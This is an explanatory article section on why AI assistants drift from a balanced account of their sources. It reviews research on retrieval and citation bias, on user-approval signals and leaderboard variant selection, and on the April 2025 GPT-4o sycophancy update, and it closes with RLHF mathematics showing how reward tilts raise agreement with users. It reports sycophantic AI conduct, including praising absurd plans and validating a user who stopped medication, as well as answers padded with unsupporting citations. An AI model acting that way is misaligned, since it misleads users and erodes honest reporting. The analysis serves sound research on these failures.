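All three of WARP's collections consist of opinions about products and services, which fit fairly well on a line from bad to good. Views on the carbon tax don't, because someone who wants the revenue returned to households and someone who wants it spent on railways could both score +20. The target, like web text, also represents only the people who write, and those who write reviews tend to have strong feelings.

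### Writing the summary

A balanced set of documents can still produce an unbalanced answer. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) ruled out unbalanced retrieval by giving models one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning article for each of 1,907 questions. They then split the answers into individual facts and looked for slanted ones, meaning facts whose selection or emphasis could sway a reader even if true.

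The models repeated slanted facts from some sides more than others. Newer and larger models were no less biased, but the side they favoured most changed from one generation to the next, so the bias doesn't look like a fixed political leaning. Four methods for reducing bias worked mostly by shortening the answers, which removed useful facts along with slanted ones. People agreed only moderately about which facts were slanted, so small differences between models mean little.

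Summaries also tend to underrepresent minority opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested summaries of 300 opinions per topic and found that minority opinions scored lower for representation with every model and on every topic. The gap was small, about 0.036 on the study's scale, but 34 times the gap between randomly chosen groups.

One fairly simple remedy is to write several summaries and keep the best. In *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025) had a small Llama model write nine summaries of a political perspective, then used another model to choose the one that covered the source's main points most fully and faithfully. This worked better than asking a model to criticise and revise its own summary. But choosing the best summary can't recover a view that retrieval has already lost.

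### What commercial systems leave out

Outsiders usually can't inspect each step of a commercial system, but they can compare its answers with the pages it cites. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, March 2026) did this with 11,000 real Google queries on 11 topics. It compared GPT-4o-mini with and without web search, Google's AI Overviews, Perplexity's search combined with Grok 4.1 Fast, and ordinary Google results.

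The models are old by now. OpenAI released GPT-4o-mini in July 2024, Grok 4.1 Fast dates from November 2025, and the researchers couldn't tell which version of Gemini wrote the AI Overviews. The queries are from about 2018, and most are requests for information rather than opinions.

The systems relied on quite different sources. Among each system's 100 most-cited websites, GPT-4o-mini with search had an overlap of 24% with AI Overviews and 25% with ordinary Google results. These percentages exaggerate the difference because they divide the number of shared sites by the total number of sites on the two lists, counting shared sites once. An overlap of 25% means that two systems shared 40 of their top 100 sites. AI Overviews and ordinary Google results overlapped by 68%, or about 81 sites.

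Social media and forums made up 13.4% of the citations in ordinary Google results, 8.5% in AI Overviews and 0.1% for GPT-4o-mini with search. Citing them so rarely may be sensible for a question about cell biology, but for a question about what people think, it leaves out many of the places where they express their views.

AI search engines use at least as wide a range of websites overall as traditional ones, but a user who reads a single answer sees only a few of them. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI search engines with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries. The AI engines spread their citations slightly more evenly across websites, and 37% of all the websites in the study appeared only in AI results. However, an AI answer cited 4.3 pages on average, while a traditional results page listed 10.3.

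*Answer Bubbles* also reports a loss of hedging. Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of the text from GPT-4o-mini without search, 1.5% with search and 1.0% in AI Overviews. Perplexity with Grok, at 2.2%, was much closer to GPT-4o-mini without search. Words expressing certainty also became rarer, but by less, so the text sounded more assertive on balance.

This finding doesn't establish that the summaries removed doubts their sources had expressed, because it compares them with answers from a model that had no search, not with the cited pages. It is reasonable for a model to hedge less when it has just looked up an answer. The drop in hedging would matter more for a question like the carbon tax, where leaving out "some economists think" can present one side's opinion as fact.

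In another test, the researchers split the answers into individual claims and used a language model to estimate how far each cited page supported them. In AI Overviews, support from social media and forum pages was 22 percentage points below the average for the sources cited in the same answers. The other systems cited too few such pages to test. Support from pages with a negative tone was 14 points below average in AI Overviews and 10 points below in Perplexity, with no clear effect for GPT-4o-mini.

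So a link to Reddit under an answer is weak evidence that the answer includes what people on Reddit wrote. Still, Huang and colleagues don't judge whether the neglected pages deserved more space. Some may have been repetitive, irrelevant or wrong. Their method also somewhat favours long pages, which have more passages that might support a claim.

Even when forum posts get into an answer, the personal experience that made them worth reading can be lost. Goyal and colleagues found that Reddit Answers was less likely to choose comments written as personal experience, and that its summaries used "I" and "my" far less than the comments they drew on. A comment like "I took this job and regretted it" can easily become general career advice.

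### Curated collections and the open web

A developer could avoid poor sources by limiting the assistant to documents that editors have approved. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Iceland before a referendum on resuming talks to join the European Union. An information service run by the University of Iceland used Google's Gemini models to answer each of 287 questions twice, once from about 670 articles that its editors had approved and once from the open web. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the answers.

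Open-web answers addressed the question in 91.5% of the evaluations, and curated answers in 48.5%. The approved articles dated from 2011 to 2013, so they often had nothing on the current debate. In those cases, the model usually reported that the information was missing instead of making something up. The gap was widest for questions about the positions that different sides took, which are the most important ones for a mirror design to answer. Curated retrieval failed on 59% of them.

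Reviewers objected to at least one source in 35% of the answers drawn from the open web, mostly because they considered it untrustworthy, and in 6% of the answers drawn from the curated collection. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because reviewers could mark curated articles only as outdated and web pages only as untrustworthy or irrelevant. When the curated collection did cover a question, reviewers considered 87% of its answers publishable with minor edits, compared with 72% of the web answers that addressed the question.

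Neither a curated collection nor the open web solves the problem of balance. Editors choose what balance a curated collection aims for, and an old collection reproduces the debate as it stood years ago. The open web is current, but the developer has little control over what the model cites. In a separate test, adding a list of trusted websites to the instructions raised those sites' share of citations only from 12% to 21%.

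Small technical changes may matter more than such instructions. In its 287 open-web answers, the service never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, and the Icelandic news outlets it cited had audiences to the right of the population. In the separate test, the same model answered the same questions with nearly the same instructions, but it cited RÚV 50 times, and the outlets' audiences matched the population politically. The two runs took place a few days apart, and the test asked for citations in a structured list instead of taking them from the written answer. That formatting choice had no political purpose, but it may have been enough to change the political leaning of the cited outlets' audiences.

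## How user approval is measured and used to choose models

Besides losing views by accident, an assistant can drift from its sources because its developer wants to please users. Developers collect a lot of data on what people like and use it to train models and decide which version to release. The main signals are paired comparisons, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, votes on public leaderboards, and return visits during live tests.

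### Paired comparisons

The paired comparisons used to train a reward model rarely record why the rater preferred one answer to the other. The data look the same whether the rater preferred it because it was correct or because it agreed with their views.

Researchers therefore have to infer the reasons from patterns. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of comparisons made by crowdworkers. They had GPT-4 label how the answers differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs, and then predicted people's choices from the labels. The predictions were right for 71% of new pairs, about as accurate as those of a large reward model trained on the same data.

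Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer won, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement could therefore raise a 50% chance to about 56% at most. Truthfulness also improved an answer's chances. When the researchers optimised answers against the reward model used for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

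Agreement isn't always a fault, because users are often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement. At Meta, they had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and score how far each answer agreed with it, from a strong challenge to explicit validation. The model's verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched those of most human labellers on 92% of 299 test items.

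They applied this to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena contains votes from visitors to a public website, who judge answers to their own prompts. Community Alignment contains choices made by people in five countries and was designed to capture diverse values. The table shows how often people chose the more agreeable answer minus how often they chose the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

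| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three collections. When the answers differed, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment.

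Some of the preference for agreement comes from cases in which the user was right, which weakens the idea that people simply like flattery. But the largest gap in the table is for Chatbot Arena visitors with invalid moral claims, where a preference for agreement is especially undesirable. Perhaps people are less willing to accept correction in their own conversations than in someone else's. The collections also contain different prompts and answers, so differences between the voters may not fully explain the results. Still, a developer can probably reduce the reward for agreement by changing who compares the answers and what instructions they get.

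### Votes on answers with citations

Citations should help an AI designed to reflect its sources neutrally, because they let users check an answer against those sources. But user approval will only favour accurate citations if users notice when a citation doesn't support the claim.

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes in spring 2025 from people who compared answers by two anonymous assistants with web search. They estimated how much each feature of an answer helped it win, using the same kind of formula that turns a gap between reward scores into a probability.

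Answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, the researchers also had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so an answer one unit ahead in either kind on the study's normalised scale, and otherwise equal, would win about 57% of the time. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

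These are correlations, and voters may have liked answers with many irrelevant citations for other reasons. Even so, there is no sign that voters distinguished a citation that supported a claim from one that only appeared next to it. An assistant could therefore raise its approval by adding links without representing its sources more faithfully.

Voters also slightly disfavoured answers that cited Wikipedia and slightly favoured those that cited social media or community platforms such as Substack. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or not updated quickly enough to cover recent news. That explanation is reasonable, but a model tuned on these votes would cite Wikipedia less, even though it is one of the few sources with an explicit rule about balance.

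Researchers seem less impressed by links. In *SciArena* (2025), where they compared answers about scientific literature, they clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. Answer length also mattered less than half as much as in Search Arena. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 of these comparisons and found that the researchers preferred answers that drew on a wider range of sources but contained fewer citations overall. Both effects were small, at 1.8 and 3.5 percentage points for a difference of one standard deviation.

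Those are good preferences for a mirror design, but expert judgements are expensive and developers often use language models instead. The four models that Hou and colleagues tested gave more credit for diverse citations than the researchers did, although the models could not open any of the sources. One of them, a purpose-built reward model, penalised additional citations more than three times as heavily as the researchers did. Replacing the judges can change what an assistant learns about citations, even if the questions and answers stay the same.

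### Thumbs up and thumbs down

OpenAI has used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training as well as in live tests. The ratings come from people with real questions, an advantage over paid raters, who have to imagine what someone else wanted.

A user who gives an answer a thumbs-up has no second answer to compare it with. If the answer is a one-sided summary, the developer can't tell from the rating whether the user would have preferred a balanced one. The ratings also come only from users who bother to click, and they don't include the users' reasons.

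Users' messages don't always show what they think of a model's replies. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had 1,058 people do everyday tasks with one of 20 models and privately write down what they thought of the replies. One person preparing for a trip thought a checklist was generic and was annoyed that it ignored the conference they were attending, but their next message just asked for a more structured breakdown. Leading language models had difficulty inferring such thoughts from the conversations.

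Ratings are an especially poor way to detect bias. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. An opponent of a carbon tax might therefore give a flattering answer a thumbs-up because it seemed fair.

### Public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena, is the best-known public leaderboard for AI models. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one or declares a tie. The site turns the votes into scores that account for the strength of each model's opponents.

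Companies can test unreleased models on Arena, so the votes help them decide what to release. Arena also shares conversation data from these tests, which companies can use for training. The voters are volunteers, and most conversations are short. In the Search Arena collection, which came from a tab on the same site, 78% ended after a single exchange. The votes therefore contain little information about how an assistant treats someone over several weeks.

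In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the LMArena leaderboard, surprising users who thought several lower-ranked models were better. Meta had entered a different version from the one users had, a variant "optimized for conversationality", according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and added the public version to the site.

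Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued more broadly that when a company tests many variants of a model and publishes only the best result, its score is partly luck. The researchers examined 2 million contests and found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants in the month before it released Llama 4. To demonstrate the problem, they entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. They acknowledged that several of them worked for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

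LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. LMArena says that the difference between the copies' scores was within the margin of error, and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had capacity for. It estimates that private testing adds only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says this advantage disappears as new votes arrive.

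A company that publishes only its best result tends to publish a score that is too high by chance, so the margin of error doesn't remove the problem. The copies' scores had margins of roughly 20 points either way. With errors of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. More votes per variant would reduce the errors, which makes LMArena's lower figure plausible. LMArena is also right that votes cast after the release will correct an inflated score.

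But new votes won't undo the choice of variant. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. If that gap was at least partly real, a company that released the second version would be choosing the one that visitors liked more. In a statement reported by the technology news site The Decoder, LMArena's operators wrote that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". It is positive for a popularity design, but whether it is for a mirror design depends on whether visitors prefer answers that are faithful to their sources, and the votes on citations suggest that they may not.

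The two sides also disagreed about training on leaderboard data. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of such data from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result can't be applied directly to the leaderboard. The objection is fair, but the experiment suggests that a model can learn what scores well on the leaderboard without becoming much better in general.

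The rules are now stricter. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, a score from private testing stays preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. A model listed shortly before its release must be identical to the released version. These rules should prevent another case like Llama 4, and they reduce the role of luck, but developers can still test several anonymous variants and release the most popular one.

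### Return visits and live tests

In a live A/B test, a company can record how many users of each version come back the next day or the next week. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a New York Times investigation which reported that such return rates became the key measures of success for ChatGPT. Return rates mainly affect the decision to release a model, because it is hard to attribute a user's return to any particular answer.

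The reason for a return visit is also unknown. A user may come back because an answer was excellent, because it was wrong and they need another, or because they are lonely. A test that reports averages for a small group will probably miss a serious harm to one user in 100,000.

Choosing releases by return rate is a form of optimisation, even if nobody uses the return rate in training. Suppose each update randomly makes an assistant one step more or less accurate and one step more or less agreeable. A step of accuracy changes the return rate by 1 point and a step of agreeableness changes it by 2. (The numbers are invented.) The company releases every update that raises the return rate.

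| Accuracy | Agreeableness | Return rate | Released? |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +3 | Yes |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | Yes |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | No |
| −1 | −1 | −3 | No |

Every released update makes the assistant more agreeable, and half of them make it less accurate. After 20 proposed updates, about ten will have been released, and the assistant will be ten steps more agreeable but, on average, no more accurate than when it started. Plant breeders work in much the same way. They can get bigger tomatoes by keeping the seeds of the biggest ones, without understanding the plant's genes.

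If accuracy affected return visits more than agreeableness did, the same procedure would make the assistant more accurate and leave its agreeableness unchanged on average.

A single selection decision shapes a model much less than training does. Choosing whether to release an update conveys at most one bit of information, and choosing the best of 27 variants conveys less than five, whereas a reward model can learn from many thousands of comparisons. But selection acts on everything about a model that affects the metric, including side effects nobody thought to measure. It can also reinforce training. If a developer trains several variants on user ratings and then releases the one with the best return rate, both stages can favour agreeableness.

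### Signals that disagree

These signals measure different things, so an answer that does well on one may do badly on another.

In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared what people vote for with what language models predict they will like. They collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu, and ranked the answers to each question by votes. They also prompted language models to write answers aimed at four levels of engagement, meaning readers' votes on posts, not return visits to a chatbot.

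The models aimed for higher engagement by adding claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. Real posts with more votes tended to be more emotional and more memorably phrased, and explicit reasoning had a weak negative association with votes. The researchers trained a program to predict the intended engagement level of AI-written answers from these features. It ranked other AI-written answers almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.95, but its correlation for real posts was −0.07, which is no better than guessing.

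A reasoned style that wins few votes on a public forum may still do well in a direct comparison. In one test, 100 annotators compared AI-written answers with matching real posts and said which they would rather like or endorse. They chose the AI-written answer in 60.4% of the 134 comparisons. They could usually tell the two apart, and considered the real post more human in 93% of cases.

The pattern has other possible explanations. The AI's answers may have won because they were more complete, and a post's votes depend partly on when it appeared and how many people saw it. But if the pattern holds, direct comparisons suit a mirror design better than forum votes do, because they leave more room for evidence and explanation, while tuning an assistant on forum votes would push it towards emotion.

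Popularity in a large group is also an imperfect guide to what one person will choose. In *Rushes* (Xu, Leandro and colleagues, 2026), 8,167 people played story games and repeatedly chose what should happen next, usually from four options. GPT-5 predicted 34.2% of choices correctly when given the player's history, while picking the most popular option was right 36.4% of the time. A method that learned from patterns across players was right 37.7% of the time. Choosing a plot twist is very different from judging an answer about tax, but the results give little reason to expect that a model can easily work out what each user wants.

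### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of these signals is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI said the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had seemed beneficial on its own.

One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. That would fit a later finding by Bhattacharjee and colleagues that placing a matching profile of the user directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

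The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. No test before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought that the model "felt" slightly off, and OpenAI had to decide whether their impressions should outweigh the test results. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

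The New York Times investigation, as summarised by The Decoder, gives a more damaging account. A version known internally as HH won the A/B test because its users came back more often. OpenAI's Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Managers put engagement first and approved it anyway.

OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during its hands-on testing, while the newspaper reported a specific warning about it. Both accounts could be true if the warning came outside that testing. In either case, some staff had doubts, and the company gave more weight to evidence that the model was popular.

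OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. Users soon shared absurd and alarming replies. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes ChatGPT praising a plan to sell "shit on a stick". When another user reported stopping their medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

On Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before every conversation. The original prompt had told the model to "adapt to the user's tone and preference", according to a leaked copy discussed in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025). On Monday, the company began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. The Times reported that the restored version also had problems with sycophancy.

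In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose among several personalities. In a fuller account on May 2, it promised to add tests for sycophancy, pay more attention to hands-on testing, invite some users to try models early, and explain the known limitations of each update. It also promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality traits as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good.

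The last promise matters most for a mirror design because it lets developers choose models on grounds other than popularity. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better measure than an immediate thumbs-up, but users can be satisfied for years with an assistant that agrees with them.

### What OpenAI has done since

Outsiders had little means of checking OpenAI's fixes. Georgetown Law noted that by the end of July 2025 the company had published only general descriptions of them and had not arranged independent verification.

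OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was much less sycophantic and listed this among the model's main advances. On the company's own test, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 14.5, the main version of GPT-5 scored 5.2 and the version that reasons at length scored 4, according to figures collected in Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*. In early live measurements, sycophantic answers became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones, according to Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*. The live figures are more reassuring because they come from ordinary use rather than from prompts the company wrote.

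However, The Decoder reports that OpenAI gave ChatGPT a warmer tone again in October 2025 and brought back customisable personalities, because many users missed the friendliness of GPT-4o. This didn't necessarily reverse the improvement, since a warm assistant can still correct people, but it shows how user approval can push a company back towards a style it has just tried to restrain.

The GPT-5 scores are now more than a year old. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and none of the seven main points in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the model is about sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the related problem of emotional dependence. The model is not supposed to encourage exclusive or dependent relationships with users of any age, and it did better than its predecessor on tests of emotional reliance for users under 18. However, an assistant can avoid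 making a teenager dependent on it and still agree too readily with an adult who has the facts wrong.

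## What happens when one training objective pursues both aims

After collecting ratings or comparisons, a developer has to combine them in training with what the base model learned from text. The standard method does this with a single formula, which can be used to calculate how far an assistant's answers can be expected to drift from its sources as the developer gives approval more weight.

### The standard objective

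Write π_base(y|x) for the probability that the starting model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and π(y|x) for the probability that the tuned assistant gives it. The reward model's score for the answer is r(x,y). Training adjusts π to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward under π − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base)

The first term rises when the assistant gives answers that score well. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls β the tilt strength. A larger β shrinks the penalty, so reward counts for more. (Many papers write the penalty as β instead of 1/β, which reverses the meaning. The numbers below follow the convention used here.)

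KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

KL(π ‖ π_base) = Σ π(y|x) × log(π(y|x) / π_base(y|x))

The sum runs over all possible answers, and the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the starting model opposes a carbon tax in 40% of its answers. An assistant that always opposed it would have a divergence of log(1/0.4), or about 0.9. If the starting model had opposed the tax in only 1% of its answers, the divergence would be log(100), or about 4.6. The penalty is infinite if the assistant ever gives an answer that the starting model never gives, so this kind of training can only change how often the assistant gives answers that were already possible.

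The best π has a simple form:

π*(y|x) = π_base(y|x) × e^(β r(x,y)) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Shapira and colleagues include a short proof. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of π*:

r(x,y) = (1/β) × [log(π*(y|x) / π_base(y|x)) + log Z(x)]

Putting this into the objective makes π_base cancel, which leaves:

(1/β) × log Z(x) − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π*)

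The first part is the same for every π. The second part is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is optimal.

The formula multiplies the two aims together. π_base stands for the mirror, although it is an imperfect one and has usually been through some instruction tuning already. The exponential stands for popularity. For any two answers, the formula reduces to a rule about odds:

new odds = old odds × e^(β × reward gap)

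The effect depends only on the product of the tilt strength β and the reward gap. A β of 3 with a gap of 1 has the same effect as a β of 1 with a gap of 3, so a value of β means little without knowing the scale of the rewards.

### A reward for agreeing with the user

In the carbon tax example, 60 of the 100 sources favour the tax and 40 oppose it. Suppose the starting model matches them, supporting the tax in 60% of its answers and opposing it in 40%. An opponent of the tax asks for the model's view, and the reward model scores the opposing answer one point higher because that answer agrees with the user. With a one-point lead, the opposing answer would be preferred in about 73% of comparisons with the supporting one.

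At β = 1, the odds of a hostile answer rise from 0.4/0.6 to 0.4e/0.6, which raises the share of hostile answers from 40% to 64%. The table also shows what happens if supporters get the same one-point premium for agreement, and what an auditor would find after pooling the answers given to 60 supporters and 40 opponents.

| Tilt strength | Hostile answers to opponents | Favourable answers to supporters | Favourable answers overall |
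|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 71% | 62% |
| 1 | 64% | 80% | 62% |
| 3 | 93% | 97% | 61% |

Even a tilt strength of 0.5 makes the minority view in the sources the usual answer for opponents. At a strength of 3, nearly everyone hears their own opinion. Yet the last column hardly changes, so an audit of the pooled answers would miss the problem.

### A majority view that grows

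The tilt also distorts answers when the reward model has no information about the user. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer the favourable answer and 40% the hostile one, whoever is asking. A reward model that fits those choices exactly scores the favourable answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The odds of the favourable answer are 1.5 to 1 before the tilt and 1.5 × 1.5^β to 1 after it.

At a tilt strength of β = 1, the majority view rises from 60% to 69%. It reaches 92% at β = 5 and about 99% at β = 10. This happens even though nobody in the example asked for flattery, because the majority is counted once in the text and β more times in the ratings. If the starting model had been evenly split, β = 1 would have reproduced the raters' 60/40 division exactly.

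*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves the general version of this result for two answers. If a share *p* of raters prefers an answer, the optimal assistant gives it with a probability proportional to π_base × p^β, where π_base is the starting model's probability of giving that answer and β is the tilt strength. The paper reports that developers usually choose settings equivalent to tilt strengths between 10 and 100. At a strength of 10, with an evenly split starting model, an answer that 80% of raters prefer would appear 99.9999% of the time.

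That figure describes where training would end up with a perfectly flexible model and unlimited time. Real training stops earlier, and real reward models learn people's preferences only roughly, so a real assistant may keep more of the minority view. But training still clearly pushes towards the majority preference, on trivial choices as well as political ones. If 60% of raters slightly prefer one of two synonyms, the optimal assistant will use that word nearly every time. Slocum and colleagues connect this to research showing that words ChatGPT favours suddenly became much more common in academic papers.

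### Choosing the best of several answers

A developer can get a similar tilt without further training. In best-of-*N* sampling, the model writes *N* answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

If the hostile answer always scores higher with an opponent of the tax, the user gets a favourable answer only when all *N* drafts are favourable. The chance of a hostile answer is therefore:

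1 − 0.6^N

Two drafts give 64%, the same as training with β = 1. Four give 87% and eight give 98%.

Best-of-*N* depends only on which answer ranks first. Adding a hundredth of a point for agreement would have almost no effect on training at β = 1, but it would produce these percentages under best-of-*N* if the agreeing answer always scored higher. In practice, the effect is weaker because a well-written answer that disagrees can outscore a poor one that agrees.

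Views that are rare in the starting model are harder to promote this way. If only 1% of drafts express a view, it appears in a set of 16 drafts about 15% of the time, however highly the reward model scores it.

### When training increases sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues generalise these calculations to any trait an answer can have. Let *g* be 1 if an answer agrees with a mistake in the user's prompt and 0 if it doesn't. Their covariance theorem gives the exact change in how often the optimal assistant agrees:

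change in average *g* = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance, calculated over the starting model's answers, is positive if e^(βr) tends to be larger for answers with the trait than for those without it. In the carbon tax example, with *g* marking hostile answers and β = 1, the formula gives 0.41/1.69, or 24 percentage points, which is the rise from 40% to 64%.

The theorem implies that a confident starting model offers some protection. If a model endorses a certain mistake in 1% of its answers, a one-point premium for agreement at β = 1 raises that to 2.7%. The same premium moved the carbon tax answers by 24 points because the starting model was divided. A tilt can therefore shift answers most on contested questions, where users most need a fair account of the disagreement.

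The spread of rewards also matters. With a weak tilt, agreement increases if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. With a strong tilt, a few exceptional answers can determine the outcome. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every agreeing answer scores 1, while most corrections score 0 and a few score much higher. Suppose 5% of corrections are superb and score 3, and the starting model agrees half the time. At β = 1, agreement rises to 58%. At β = 3, it falls to about 5%, because almost all the answers are now superb corrections. More pressure towards approval can therefore make an assistant more honest, provided that it sometimes writes a correction that people rate very highly.

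### Tracing the premium to people's choices

The premium for agreement has to come from somewhere, and in RLHF it comes from comparisons. Shapira and colleagues show that only one kind of comparison matters: a mixed pair, in which one answer agrees with the user's mistake and the other corrects it. For each such pair they take the log-odds that people prefer the agreeing answer, then average over all pairs:

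B(x) = average of log(P / (1 − P))

*P* is the chance that people choose the agreeing answer. If they choose it 60% of the time in every pair, B is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. When the reward model's formula can fit people's choices exactly, B equals the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers, so a positive B means that a weak tilt will increase sycophancy. If the fit is imperfect, this still holds as long as B is large compared with the error.

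B can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement still wins 54% of all comparisons. But log-odds give heavy defeats a lot of weight, so B is about −0.09 and a weak tilt reduces sycophancy. A developer who checks only how often raters prefer the agreeing answer could wrongly predict that sycophancy will rise.

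The researchers conjecture, but didn't test, that B is higher when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as visitors to Chatbot Arena do.

They did test how often the premium exists. In some prompts, the user asked a question and tentatively suggested a wrong answer, such as that muscle can turn into fat. In others, the user challenged the assistant's first answer and asked whether it was sure. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on the 30 to 40% of prompts mentioned earlier, and slightly more often when the user challenged the assistant. The rate was similar for three reward models of about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

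They then used best-of-*N* to check whether the gap predicts behaviour. As *N* grew, assistants became more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the rest. This is the most convincing part of the experiment, because a separate model had written the answers used to measure the gap. An RLHF-trained version of the assistant was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

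The 30 to 40% figure is less secure. To get enough answers of each kind, the researchers asked for one set that supported the user and another that put accuracy first. The supportive answers may also have been warmer or more confident, and the reward models may have scored them higher for that reason. These models were small and public, and commercial developers often use much larger ones. A few prompts also didn't contain a real mistake, such as one where the user asks the assistant its favourite colour and suggests blue.

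### Correcting the reward

Shapira and colleagues also work out the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts a penalty λ from any answer that agrees with a false belief:

corrected reward = r − λ × agreement

λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀))

Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its corrections. If agreement brings no advantage, the penalty λ is zero. If every agreeing answer gets one extra point of reward, λ is 1 and the assistant goes back to agreeing as often as the starting model did.

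This correction is appealing because it leaves everything else alone. Two answers that agree with the user lose the same amount of reward, so the clearer one still scores higher, as does the clearer of two answers that correct the user. Shapira and colleagues prove that the resulting assistant is the closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced, among all assistants that agree no more often than the starting model.

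The combined objective is harder to use than its formula suggests because the developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement with the user. An answer can favour the user's view by leaving things out. The carbon tax answer gave supporters only half a sentence, but a simple detector might record that it mentioned both sides. Training against a faulty detector would teach the assistant to agree in ways that the detector misses.

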